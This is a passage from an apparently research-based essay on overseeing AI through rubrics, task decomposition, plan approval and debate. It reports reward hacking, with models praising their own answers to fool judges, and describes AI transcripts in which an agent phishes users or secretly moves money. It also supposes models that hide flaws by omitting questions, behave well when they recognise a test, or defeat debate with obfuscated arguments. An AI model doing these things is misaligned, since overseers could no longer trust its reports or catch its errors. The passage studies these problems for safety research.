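| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score for the list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten criteria in a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

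Changing the combining rule clearly helps, while shortening the answers barely does, but every version still loses at least 17 points of appropriateness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining loss to the reward still being summed across groups, but the version with a single group has no such sum and does no better. This suggests that the lists also lack something important, as Mahmoud and colleagues argue. For example, grouping the bleach criteria wouldn't stop the vinegar answer from getting full marks.

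The effect also depends on the subject. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Many medical criteria only check whether an answer mentions something, which makes them easy to satisfy without much thought. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports that as a model's total rubric score rose, its scores for some aspects of quality fell, because the model favoured the aspects with the most criteria. A splitter can therefore change what a model learns just by writing five criteria about one aspect and one about another.

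### Fixing the rubric or revising it during training

The main argument for fixing a split early is that the system under test can't influence it. Dietrich's central-bank chair could get the desired verdict because the chair chose the questions after learning how the members would vote. Experts who finish a rubric before any answers exist can't tailor it to a particular answer, and they have time to check it. They can use the same criteria for every system and compare the scores. PaperBench also hides the rubric from the systems it tests.

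Hiding the rubric works less well in training, because the model gets thousands of scores and can learn from them what the criteria reward. The model can't change the criteria, but it can adapt to them, and the rubric stays the same even when new behaviour appears.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such behaviour, in which models praise their own answers, for example by claiming that their advice is the most relevant. This often fools the judge. The paper also gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that says so gets full marks even if it adds irrelevant chemistry, and it earns nothing extra for the useful remark that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

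Their solution is to add criteria during training:

1. The current model and an earlier version each answer the same question.
2. Another model lists the differences between the two answers that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns the important ones into new criteria.
3. After eight such comparisons and the removal of duplicates, the judge scores the answers on the old and new criteria together.

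This improved results by up to 8% over training with a fixed rubric. Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm that missing criteria can do. Let *g* be the direction in which training would change the model if the rubric were complete, and *ĝ* the direction in which it changes the model with the actual rubric. Then

‖*g* − *ĝ*‖ ≤ *G* × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where *G* measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's answers are to small changes in the model. One missing criterion that matters a lot can therefore do more harm than ten trivial ones. But the proof assumes that true quality is itself a weighted sum of criteria. This is doubtful in medicine, where good advice about rest doesn't make up for a missed emergency.

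Revising the rubric also loses some of the protection of fixing it in advance. The new criteria have to come from differences between the two answers, so the models' answers partly determine what the judge looks for. If both answers recommend vinegar, comparing them may not reveal the error.

Several projects try to limit this risk by keeping the rubric close to an original. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric-writing model alongside the model that answers, and rewards the rubric writer partly for staying close to rubrics prepared in advance. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the model's errors but preserves the requirements the first rubric was meant to express. Staying close to the original prevents drift, but it also preserves anything the original author misunderstood.

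There is some evidence that revision makes rubrics more complete. On 50 test cases, *SkillCoach* (2026) found that rubrics covered 71.6% of human-identified key points before revision and 83.7% after. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), the share of criteria that named a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0% during training. Such criteria are easier to mark, but they may still reward the wrong things.

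Other projects leave the rubric unchanged during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step so the model can't tune its answers to one fixed list. Neither method can reward something the splitter never thought of.

A developer can also keep some criteria out of training and use them only for testing. The medical experiment used the consensus criteria this way, and measuring coverage alone would have suggested progress. But experts who write a separate list may overlook the same things, much as professional mechanics overlooked missing branches in a fault tree. Mahmoud and colleagues avoided this problem by having judges compare whole answers without any list. This works well for medical advice of a few thousand characters, but it is impossible for work that nobody can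 judge as a whole.

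## What happens when a model chooses the split?

PaperBench's rubric writers needed several weeks for each paper, which is far too slow if every question needs its own list of subquestions. A language model can write a list in seconds and fit it to the question. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, consider model-written lists suitable for tasks with no standard structure, but they warn that a model may skip necessary subtasks or add irrelevant ones. People often compromise by writing an outline and having a model fill in the details, though they still have to get the top-level split right.

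### An experiment with delegated subtasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* describes an experiment in which a model split questions and people helped where it was unsure. The researchers used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and questions from eight existing tests:

1. The model split each question into subtasks, answered them all, and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1.
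2. Subtasks with a confidence below 0.8 went to people, who could also override the model's other answers.
3. The model combined all the sub-answers into a final answer.

The model therefore chose how to split each question, decided which subtasks people had to answer, and combined the answers. On average it produced 8.86 subtasks per question and sent 20% of them to people.

The researchers compared this with people answering whole questions and with the model working alone. They used 122 questions on which the model had been least confident, so all the scores are low. The table gives the number of correct answers, going by the majority where several people answered:

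| Type of question | Questions | People alone | Model alone | Delegated subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up and combine (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard specialist questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
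| Deceptive behaviour by an AI (three tests) | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Delegation worked best on FACTS Search, where a typical task is to name a politician who took up a post in the year that two other events happened. Each fact needs a separate search. The model had low confidence on nearly half of these subtasks, so people looked up the answers, and the combined results were better than those of people or the model alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, delegation got two questions right that neither people nor the model had answered correctly alone, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and one about textiles.

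On QuALITY, accuracy rose from 37.5% for people alone to 62.5% with the split, but the model also scored 62.5% without any split, and it sent people only 0.5% of the subtasks. The researchers suggest that the split helped by focusing attention on the relevant passages. A simpler explanation is that the model did nearly all the reading and was better at it than people.

On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell from 50% for people alone to 8.3% when a model chose the split. The only success was a chemistry problem with a natural sequence of steps. The other eleven problems required several kinds of expert knowledge at once, such as interpreting a molecule's spectrum while working out its symmetry. On some of them, the model answered every subtask with a confidence of at least 0.90, asked people nothing, and still reached the wrong answer. The researchers attribute this to wrong sub-answers that the recombination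 step could not detect. The 50% for people may be slightly too high, because the correct answer was always the first option and people favoured it.

The split is more clearly incomplete in some of the BIG-Bench puzzles. The model translated each character's statement into formal logic, with a confidence of 1.00, but left out the subtask of finding which statements could be true together. A person could therefore confirm every translation without solving the puzzle.

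### Ten questions about gardening

The deception questions were about whether an AI's behaviour in a transcript was suspicious. In one transcript, an AI tutor chats about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this question into ten subtasks on topics such as removing weeds, choosing ground cover and keeping cats away. In another transcript, an AI agent secretly moves money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini wrote 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered all of them confidently and sent none to people. Neither list included a subtask about whether the AI was doing anything suspicious.

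The paper's main text describes this as no gain, but its appendix shows that delegation got all 17 deception questions wrong. About a third of the transcripts in the full tests were honest, so even a system that always answered "not suspicious" should have got a few right, unless these 17 included no honest ones. The final answers may often not have addressed the question at all.

People can often make this judgment when they see the whole transcript. In a larger sample that included the gardening type of conversation, they were right 83% of the time and the model 82%. Splitting the transcripts by topic meant that people were no longer asked for this judgment, the only one they were good at making.

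Sending uncertain leaves to people can't fix this, because a question that isn't on the list has no confidence score. On the three deception tests, the model's confidence in its overall answers was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Without the deception questions, delegation got 36 of 105 right, people got 34, and the model got 32. So one kind of bad split accounts for the overall loss, although differences this small could easily be chance. The samples are tiny, and one of the deception tests supplied only four questions. The 59 people who answered subtasks were lay workers, and specialists might have got some of the missed science questions right. The results also come from only one model and one way of prompting it to split tasks, and current models would probably do better.

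The paper is inconsistent about whether these people saw the model's proposed answers. The answers appear in its descriptions of the method and the interface, but according to the results section, people worked without them. Another group in the study, who saw the model's two most likely answers, went along with wrong suggestions 61% of the time. So if the people answering subtasks also saw the model's answers, they were a much weaker independent check.

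The researchers suggest identifying the type of question first, so that a question about deception gets subtasks about the AI's behaviour. They would also require every list of subtasks to include the step that settles the answer. Both changes would probably have helped here. But somebody has to recognise which step that is, and GPT-5-mini failed to do this even when the question was about suspicious behaviour.

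### Do people catch a bad plan?

One safeguard is to have a person approve the model's split before any work begins. Many AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, already show the user a plan for approval.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. An older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote the plans, and three of the six had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct outcome. Depending on the task and the group, only 3% to 27% distrusted a flawed plan.

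In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in a single step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it missed a transaction every time it followed the original plan. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, 11% and 20% of people distrusted it.

Some of the misplaced trust was understandable. The currency plan was flawed because it broke a rule specific to the software, which participants had only just learned in a tutorial. Trusting the credit card plan was also reasonable. The experts who graded the plans marked it down, but the agent still completed that task correctly more than 70% of the time when nobody could edit the plan.

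About half the participants could edit the plans, but this did not reliably help. On a scale from 1 to 5, their changes raised the currency plan's score from 2.0 to about 2.3 on average. They lowered the scores of the three plans that were already perfect from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested ways to make people think harder before approving an AI's plan. They showed 214 people AI plans for writing tasks, along with drafts that followed those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which in one case was a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and imagine that it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

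In the raw results, people who had considered the plan's assumptions accepted faulty work least often, though the difference from the control group wasn't statistically significant. But an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks linked the question about assumptions to less accurate feedback than no question. The experiment therefore gives no firm reason to prefer either question to a plain button. Both questions also direct attention to the listed steps, so they probably wouldn't help much with a step missing from the list.

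Better interfaces may not be enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports similar overconfidence among 36 people who worked on programming tasks with an agent and often missed hidden defects in its work.

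More context does seem to help when people approve single actions. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the next action, and between 24% and 33% when they also saw the user's original instructions and the earlier steps.

These results fill a gap in the fault-tree evidence, because nobody had asked the mechanics to look for missing branches. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had to say directly whether a plan would work, and most still trusted the flawed ones. But they were ordinary users judging an old model's plans, and an expert with an hour to check a plan might do much better.

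Mistakes in a plan can also affect later checks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that some software developers check an agent's plan instead of its code, because they assume the agent followed the plan. If the plan omits a security test, these developers are unlikely to notice that the agent didn't run one.

### Lead agents that divide the work

Some AI products already rely on a model to split tasks. In Anthropic's research feature, which the company described in June 2025, a lead agent divides a question into subtasks and gives them to other agents that search in parallel. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company as finding that this works especially well for broad questions with several independent lines of enquiry.

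According to ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, which summarises Anthropic's account, each agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions of the lead agent could give short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. Without more detail, agents duplicated each other's work, left gaps or failed to find what they needed. This account is useful because it comes from people who built such a system, but it doesn't show how often the gaps occurred or how many remain.

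Teaching slides from UT Austin recommend telling each agent exactly what to deliver, when to stop and what to leave alone. These boundaries prevent duplicated work, but they can hide interactions like the one between the two drugs.

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well models split tasks and recover from mistakes. In their test of splitting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the correct three steps in all 20 tasks. But the tasks were arithmetic problems such as (3 + 4) × (5 + 2), where the brackets already mark the split.

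The tests of recovery are more informative, although they simulated faults by changing the prompts of a single agent that worked through a chain of calculations. The agent reached the right final answer 30% of the time when an instruction was ambiguous, but never when bad information had entered the chain unnoticed. In the latter case, trying again repeated the mistake.

A version of the agent that was allowed to correct earlier errors repaired 67% of the less visible faults when the researchers gave it the correct value from the previous stage, but only 8% when they didn't. In these tests, the agent seldom recovered without something outside the chain to check its work against.

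Splitting can also make a system's failures easier to see. Chen, Cheng and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *SheetMind*, tested GPT-5-mini on 221 spreadsheet tasks, with and without a manager agent that split each instruction into subtasks:

| Result | No manager | With a manager |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55% | 57% |
| Wrong, but the system reported that it had finished | 33% | 25% |
| Visibly incomplete | 12% | 19% |

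The small gain in accuracy could be due to chance, but the fall in silent errors probably isn't. A user who knows that a subtask never finished can look into it, whereas a wrong total in a tidy spreadsheet may go unnoticed for months. The manager helped most with formulas. It slightly hurt performance on pivot tables, where there was nothing useful to split because the system could create them with a single command.

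The experiment also gives limited support for local judgments. A separate agent checked the work after every action. It rejected 76% of the actions when it had to judge whether the whole subtask was complete, mostly because later steps were still to come, but 4% when it had to judge only whether the action had achieved its own purpose.

For oversight, the fall in silent errors is the best argument here for letting a model choose the split. But the alarm for unfinished subtasks doesn't catch a subtask that the manager never wrote.

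### What a model learns when it learns to split

GPT-5-mini split the transcripts in response to a prompt. Developers can also train a model to write splits, and what it learns depends on what the training rewards.

In *imitation*, the model sees questions together with the lists that people wrote for them, and training makes those lists more likely. If a person wrote list *D* for question *Q*, training reduces

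−log *P*(*D* | *Q*)

where *P*(*D* | *Q*) is the probability that the model would write the same list. Christiano and colleagues' second model, which learned to copy a person's choice of subquestions, is an example. This rewards resemblance to human lists, whether or not those lists worked. If doctors forget to ask about drug interactions in 30% of cases, a perfect imitator will forget about as often. Imitation also offers little guidance for tasks that no person knows how to split, although a model may generalise from easier ones.

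The alternative is to reward the outcome. The model proposes several splits, other copies answer the leaves, and a program compares each combined answer with one already known to be correct. Training then makes the successful splits more likely. In effect it increases

Σ *P*(*D* | *Q*) × *P*(right | *D*)

where the sum covers all possible splits and *P*(right | *D*) is how often a split leads to the right answer. A model trained this way can discover splits that no person would think of. But the formula contains no term for validity, so an invalid split that usually gives the right answer can beat a valid one.

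Suppose the training data contain 100 treatment plans with two drugs each. In 30 of them a dose is unsafe, in five the doses are safe but the drugs interact dangerously, and 65 are safe. The model can ask about the two doses only, or it can add a question about the interaction. Questions about doses always get correct answers, but the harder question about the interaction gets a wrong answer 10% of the time. The average results would be:

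| | Doses only | Doses and interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plans approved | 5 | 0.5 |
| Safe plans rejected | 0 | 6.5 |
| Plans judged correctly | 95 | 93 |

A reward for correct verdicts teaches the model not to ask about the interaction, because asking about it causes more mistakes than it prevents. The developer could solve this by counting each dangerous approval as two mistakes, but someone would have to notice the problem and know which approved plans were dangerous.

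When a task is too large for people to do themselves, there may be no known answer to check the result against. A developer might then reward splits whose results people approve of, and the model would learn which lists of subquestions persuade people.

A reward for the outcome also does not train the model to use the split to reach its answer. In OrchestraBench, the model got every sum right both with and without the three-step split. A reward for the final answer would score both methods equally, although only the split gives a person intermediate results to check. If the model that recombines the answers can already solve the problem on its own, the subquestions may have no effect on the final answer.

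### Is it circular to rely on the model's split?

People oversee a model's work because they don't yet know whether they can trust the model. If they check the work by splitting the task into subquestions, the check is only as reliable as the split. If their only reason to believe the split is valid is that the model chose it, they seem to be assuming the model is trustworthy, which is what the check was supposed to establish.

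This objection doesn't apply when people supply the split, as they did for MAKER, or when they can verify a model's split themselves. Anyone who can follow the five-step proof about the linear operator can see that the steps establish the conclusion, even if an untrustworthy model wrote them.

The treatment plan is different, because no simple check shows that a list of possible dangers is complete. But even there the circle may be only partial. Suppose that ten out of every 100 pieces of work contain a serious flaw, that every leaf gets a correct answer, and that good work always passes. Flawed work then passes only if the list leaves out the question that would have exposed the flaw:

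| How often the list omits that question | Flawed work that passes | Share of passed work that is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 2 of 10 | 2.2% |
| 60% of the time | 6 of 10 | 6.3% |
| Always | 10 of 10 | 10% |

Before the check, 10% of the work was flawed. Even if the splitter fairly often leaves out the question that matters, the check reduces that share to about 2%. The check is worthless only if the splitter always leaves that question out.

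A model that splits its own work for checking may come close to that last row. If it missed the drug interaction while writing the treatment plan, it may miss it again while writing the list. If it hid a flaw on purpose, it can leave out the question that would expose it. It could also fill the list with questions that nobody can answer.

Developers can test for shared blind spots by planting known flaws in some work and counting how often the model's list includes a question that would reveal them. This gives reasonable evidence about honest mistakes if the planted flaws resemble real ones. It gives much weaker evidence about deliberate omissions, because a model that recognises the test can write good lists during it and still leave out important questions in real use.

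Another option is to have a different model write the list. If three models each miss the crucial question 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. A person could then work through the combined list, though it would contain more questions and probably raise more false alarms. But models that learned from similar data may miss similar questions, in which case the second and third lists add little. A weaker model that people have better reason to trust may not be capable enough to split the work well.

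The gardening example shows how hard it would be to tell deliberate omissions from honest ones. Nothing suggests that GPT-5-mini was trying to protect the malicious tutor. It seems to have followed the topic of the conversation and neglected the question. But a model that was trying to protect the tutor could hardly have done better than these ten sensible questions about gardening, all of which a person could answer correctly.

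The charge of circularity is partly right, because relying on a model's split requires some trust in the model, though it can require much less than trusting its answer outright. A model that gets many leaves wrong can still split tasks usefully if people answer the leaves and the model rarely omits an important question. The required trust grows as the model takes on more of the other jobs. In the delegation experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote the list, answered 80% of the leaves, chose which ones people had to answer and combined the results. When it left out the question about deception, no one else was responsible for asking it.

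## What happens when a debater chooses the split?

In a debate, the opponent has a reason to ask any subquestion the splitter left out. Suppose a debater defends the two-drug treatment plan by arguing that each drug is safe at its dose. An opponent who knows that the drugs interact can win by telling the judge. The opponent needn't care about the patient, because the game is zero-sum and any gap in one debater's split gives the other a chance to win.

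In an example from Irving and colleagues, a judge is choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge had forgotten about the passport and didn't know about the express service, but the debaters brought up both because each fact hurt the other side.

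The opponent also decides where to look. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Elizabeth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a layperson judging between two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. The judge can't tell which mistake is real, but the physicists can. If the honest one keeps steering the discussion towards the real mistake, the judge has to follow only one path through the argument, from the main claim to a single leaf. If that leaf is correct, the judge can trust the other leaves too, since an opponent who knew of a false one would have gone there instead.

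Debate therefore moves the global judgment from the judge to the opponent, who must notice what is wrong with the split and know where any false claim is.

There is some evidence that opponents do fill gaps. In an experiment in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people argued about short stories while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, but in only 74% of 96 sessions with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer about half the time. In 52% of the single-adviser sessions where the judge chose wrong, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Debates left out decisive evidence significantly less often, because the opponent could supply it. But in 46% of the debates where the judge chose wrong, the honest debater didn't make good use of the evidence in the story.

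### Physics debates at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate on harder material, with people standing in for AI systems (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020). Two debaters who understood a physics question argued before a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one by any means the rules allowed.

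Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but are easy to get wrong. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

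At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and the team planned to have workers on the crowdsourcing website Mechanical Turk judge the transcripts. These workers tended to rush. The team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one. The team then put its statistical comparisons aside and concentrated on the rules. It ran debates, mostly with its own members and contractors, worked out how the dishonest side avoided being caught, changed the rules and tried again.

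By August 2020, the team wanted outsiders to look for weaknesses in the rules. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes advertised for people "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters, who earned $30 an hour. Crowd workers who had passed a test had five minutes to judge the final round. The team's screening required judges to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them.

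Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. The debates are good evidence about how a liar can exploit a set of rules, but weak evidence about how often a liar would win.

In the free-text debates, dishonest debaters could dodge questions. One honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent understood the question but pretended not to, and asked a different one in return.

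The team responded by giving debates a fixed structure. In each round, the debaters simultaneously make their arguments, each with two to four claims in no more than 250 characters, and then object to parts of each other's argument. The next round is about one of the contested objections. This continues until no contested objections remain or the debate reaches its maximum depth. The judge then decides the whole debate based on the last round.

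A liar who could freely choose which objection to pursue could keep returning to the same irrelevant question so that the debate never reached a leaf. Under a later rule, a debater loses a small part of its score for each choice. An honest debater who knows where the false claim is gains more by winning the debate than it loses by choosing. A liar facing an honest argument has no false claim to find, so it only loses points.

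### True claims that mislead together

Dishonest debaters often split the question wrongly and then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. Barnes and colleagues noticed that honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate attacking the other side's framework than when they presented their own argument. This was one reason for making both sides present an argument at the same time.

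The structured debates made one part of this problem worse, because a debater has to choose a single claim to pursue. If the liar truthfully says that drug A is safe and that drug B is safe, an opponent who contests either claim will lose.

The solution in *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) is to include an extra question in every argument: which overall answer is better, given the questions and answers in that round? An opponent who accepts every individual claim can then contest the answer to this question. In the drug example, the next round would be about whether two drugs that are each safe could harm the patient when taken together.

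Ought asked its judges much the same question about film reviews, and they often overlooked missing evidence. In these debates, the opponent can point out the gap and support the objection with smaller claims, so judges don't have to spot it themselves.

This helps, but only if the opponent has noticed the gap and can explain it to the judge. The round about the extra question also has its own split, which may mislead too.

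### Words that change their meaning

Forcing the debaters to discuss one small claim at a time also made it easier to exploit vague language. In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with the air inside it, or only the ice. The ice alone does displace more water once the air escapes, but the ice and air together don't, and the water spills over only if the total displacement increases. The dishonest debater meant the ice alone when the opponent questioned the displacement, and the ice and air together when the opponent questioned the spill.

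A judge who saw either discussion alone would find nothing wrong with it. The honest debater could try to explain the trick, but explaining it in a few sentences about unfamiliar physics didn't work reliably.

The same trick works in the prime-counting debate. There are four primes up to 10, namely 2, 3, 5 and 7. A liar says there are five, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10:

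| Meaning of "between" | Three primes between 0 and 5? | Two primes between 5 and 10? | Can we add the counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both end points count | Yes (2, 3 and 5) | Yes (5 and 7) | No, because 5 counts twice |
| Only the upper end point counts | Yes (2, 3 and 5) | No (only 7) | Yes |

Something in the argument is false whichever meaning the liar adopts, but a liar who can change the meaning after hearing an objection can always answer it.

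Barnes first considered making debaters write down every claim they might need before the debate began, but a debate can go in far too many directions for this to work. The team's solution, *cross-examination*, has much the same effect with less writing. The system saves a copy of an AI debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning.

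If the copy says only the upper end point counts, the opponent contests the claim about 5 to 10. If it says both count, the opponent contests the addition. If the copy gives different answers when asked more than once, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team approximated this rule in its own debates. If a debater gave an unexpected answer about an earlier statement, the debate could go back to that point and the opponent could choose differently. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could have kept sending the debate back. Another version used a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate and answered for the debater.

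Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination looked promising in several practical cases. It also looked promising in theory, because in an idealised model with unlimited computing power it lets a debate settle a larger class of problems. But they worried that training AI systems to play this game could be erratic, because they suspected it has no stable best strategy. The dishonest debater does best when its saved copies agree with it but its opponent, which is also a copy of the same model, can't predict it.

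### Answers that depend on each other

An honest debater may also know that two claims can't both be true but not know which is false. Suppose a puddle on the floor must have come from either the hot pipe or the cold pipe. The liar argues that the hot pipe isn't leaking and the cold pipe isn't leaking, so there is no leak. The honest debater can see the puddle but not the pipes, so each claim about a pipe seems 50% likely to be true.

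If the honest debater gives only those two numbers, a judge who treats the claims as independent will think there is a 25% chance that neither pipe is leaking. The honest debater knows that the chance is zero, but the judge can't tell this from the two answers.

The solution is *conditioning*, in which both debaters answer each question assuming that the person who wrote the questions answered the earlier ones correctly. The honest debater now says that the claim about the hot pipe has a 50% chance of being true and that, if it is true, the claim about the cold pipe has a 0% chance. Together, these answers imply that the pipes can't both be sound.

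Once debaters state probabilities, the scoring has to change. Suppose the honest answer is that a claim is 98% likely, and a liar says 99.99%. A judge who picks whichever prediction was closer to the outcome will prefer the liar whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score debaters by how strongly the outcome supports one answer over the other. On a logarithmic scale, the liar gains about 0.02 points if the claim is true but loses about 5.3 if it is false, so exaggerating loses points on average.

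### A flaw that neither debater can find

Even with these rules, an honest debater may not know where a flaw is. The team ran into this problem when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The honest side knew that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that water would squirt further from one pipe. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step was the mistake.

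A judge might well find the argument about perpetual motion more convincing. But debate is supposed to let judges decide by examining one small claim, so that it also works in subjects where they can't weigh two large arguments against each other.

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know its conclusion is false, but it has so many steps, and so few false ones, that neither can find the flaw.

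Let *F* be the false claim that the liar wants to defend. "*A* ⇒ *F*" means "if *A* is true, then *F* is true", and counts as false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. The liar proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a claim *A* that both debaters think is about as likely to be true as false. Assert *A* and *A* ⇒ *F*, which together imply *F*.
2. To defend *A*, pick another claim *B* of the same kind. Assert *B* ⇒ *A* and (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*, which together imply *A*.
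3. To defend *A* ⇒ *F*, pick a third such claim, *C*. Assert *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) and (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*), which together imply *A* ⇒ *F*.

Since *F* is false, *A* ⇒ *F* is false if *A* is true. If *A* is false, *A* ⇒ *F* is true, because an "if" claim with a false condition counts as true. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and the debaters have no idea which.

The next level works in the same way. Splitting a true claim produces two true claims, and splitting the false one produces one true claim and one false one. The argument now has four leaves, and the false one depends on *A*, *B* and *C*:

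| If | then the only false leaf is |
|---|---|
| *A* is false and *B* is true | *B* ⇒ *A* |
| *A* is false and *B* is false | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* |
| *A* is true and *C* is true | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| *A* is true and *C* is false | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |

The liar can keep splitting, and each new level doubles the number of leaves while only one is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves. Someone who checks 20 at random has about a 2% chance of finding the false one. An honest debater who has to guess which claim to pursue at each level has about a 0.1% chance of reaching it.

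Every split in this argument is valid, so contesting the extra question won't help. Cross-examination won't help either, because the liar's terms have fixed meanings and a saved copy of the liar can't locate the flaw.

Conditioning lets the honest debater say that *A* ⇒ *F* has no chance of being true if *A* is true. But the honest debater then has to accept *A* while attacking *A* ⇒ *F*, and half the time *A* is the false claim and *A* ⇒ *F* is true. As the debate continues, the liar may collect false claims that the rules allow everyone to assume, and it is easy to defend a false conclusion with enough false assumptions.

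In a subject like physics, the liar uses a looser version of the same method. The liar looks for a claim that would help support the wrong answer, has about an even chance of being true, and sounds like something an honest expert would say. The liar then defends that claim in the same way. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

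The prime-counting debate has this weakness too. Bob can win only if he knows which half of the range Alice has miscounted. Suppose both debaters know how many primes are in a huge range but can only estimate the counts for smaller parts. Alice adds eight to the total and spreads the excess over the parts. If her estimates are otherwise good, only about eight of the 1,024 small ranges contain a mistake after ten halvings. Bob has to guess at each step, so he will probably end up at a correct count and lose.

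### Does RSA-2048 have any prime factors?

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that are extremely hard to find. Computers can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so an honest debater can know that RSA-2048 has factors other than 1 and itself without being able to name them.

Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether any such factors exist. The honest debater runs a test which shows that the number isn't prime, and splits the case for trusting the test into two claims:

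- A certain lemma is true.
- If the lemma is true, the test never wrongly reports that a number has factors.

The liar picks a number *K* and argues that there are no factors at all:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *K*.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than *K*.

The liar chooses *K* so that neither claim looks more suspicious than the other. The honest debater knows that at least one is false but can't say which. Anyone who could reliably answer such questions could find the smaller factor in roughly a thousand steps by narrowing the range. The liar can split the ranges repeatedly, so that the honest debater will almost certainly contest a range that really contains no factor.

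The liar can also copy the honest debater's defence and say, "I know there is a mistake in your proof, but I can't tell where." The judge then sees two arguments, each of which the opposing debater says is wrong but can't refute.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool anyone. The proof that the test works is fairly short, and an honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in it is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. The dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake is therefore good evidence for the proof, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor is no evidence that none exists. The trick becomes dangerous when the honest argument is also long and the judge can't tell how hard it would be to find a flaw in either argument.

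### Why can't the judge tell the difference?

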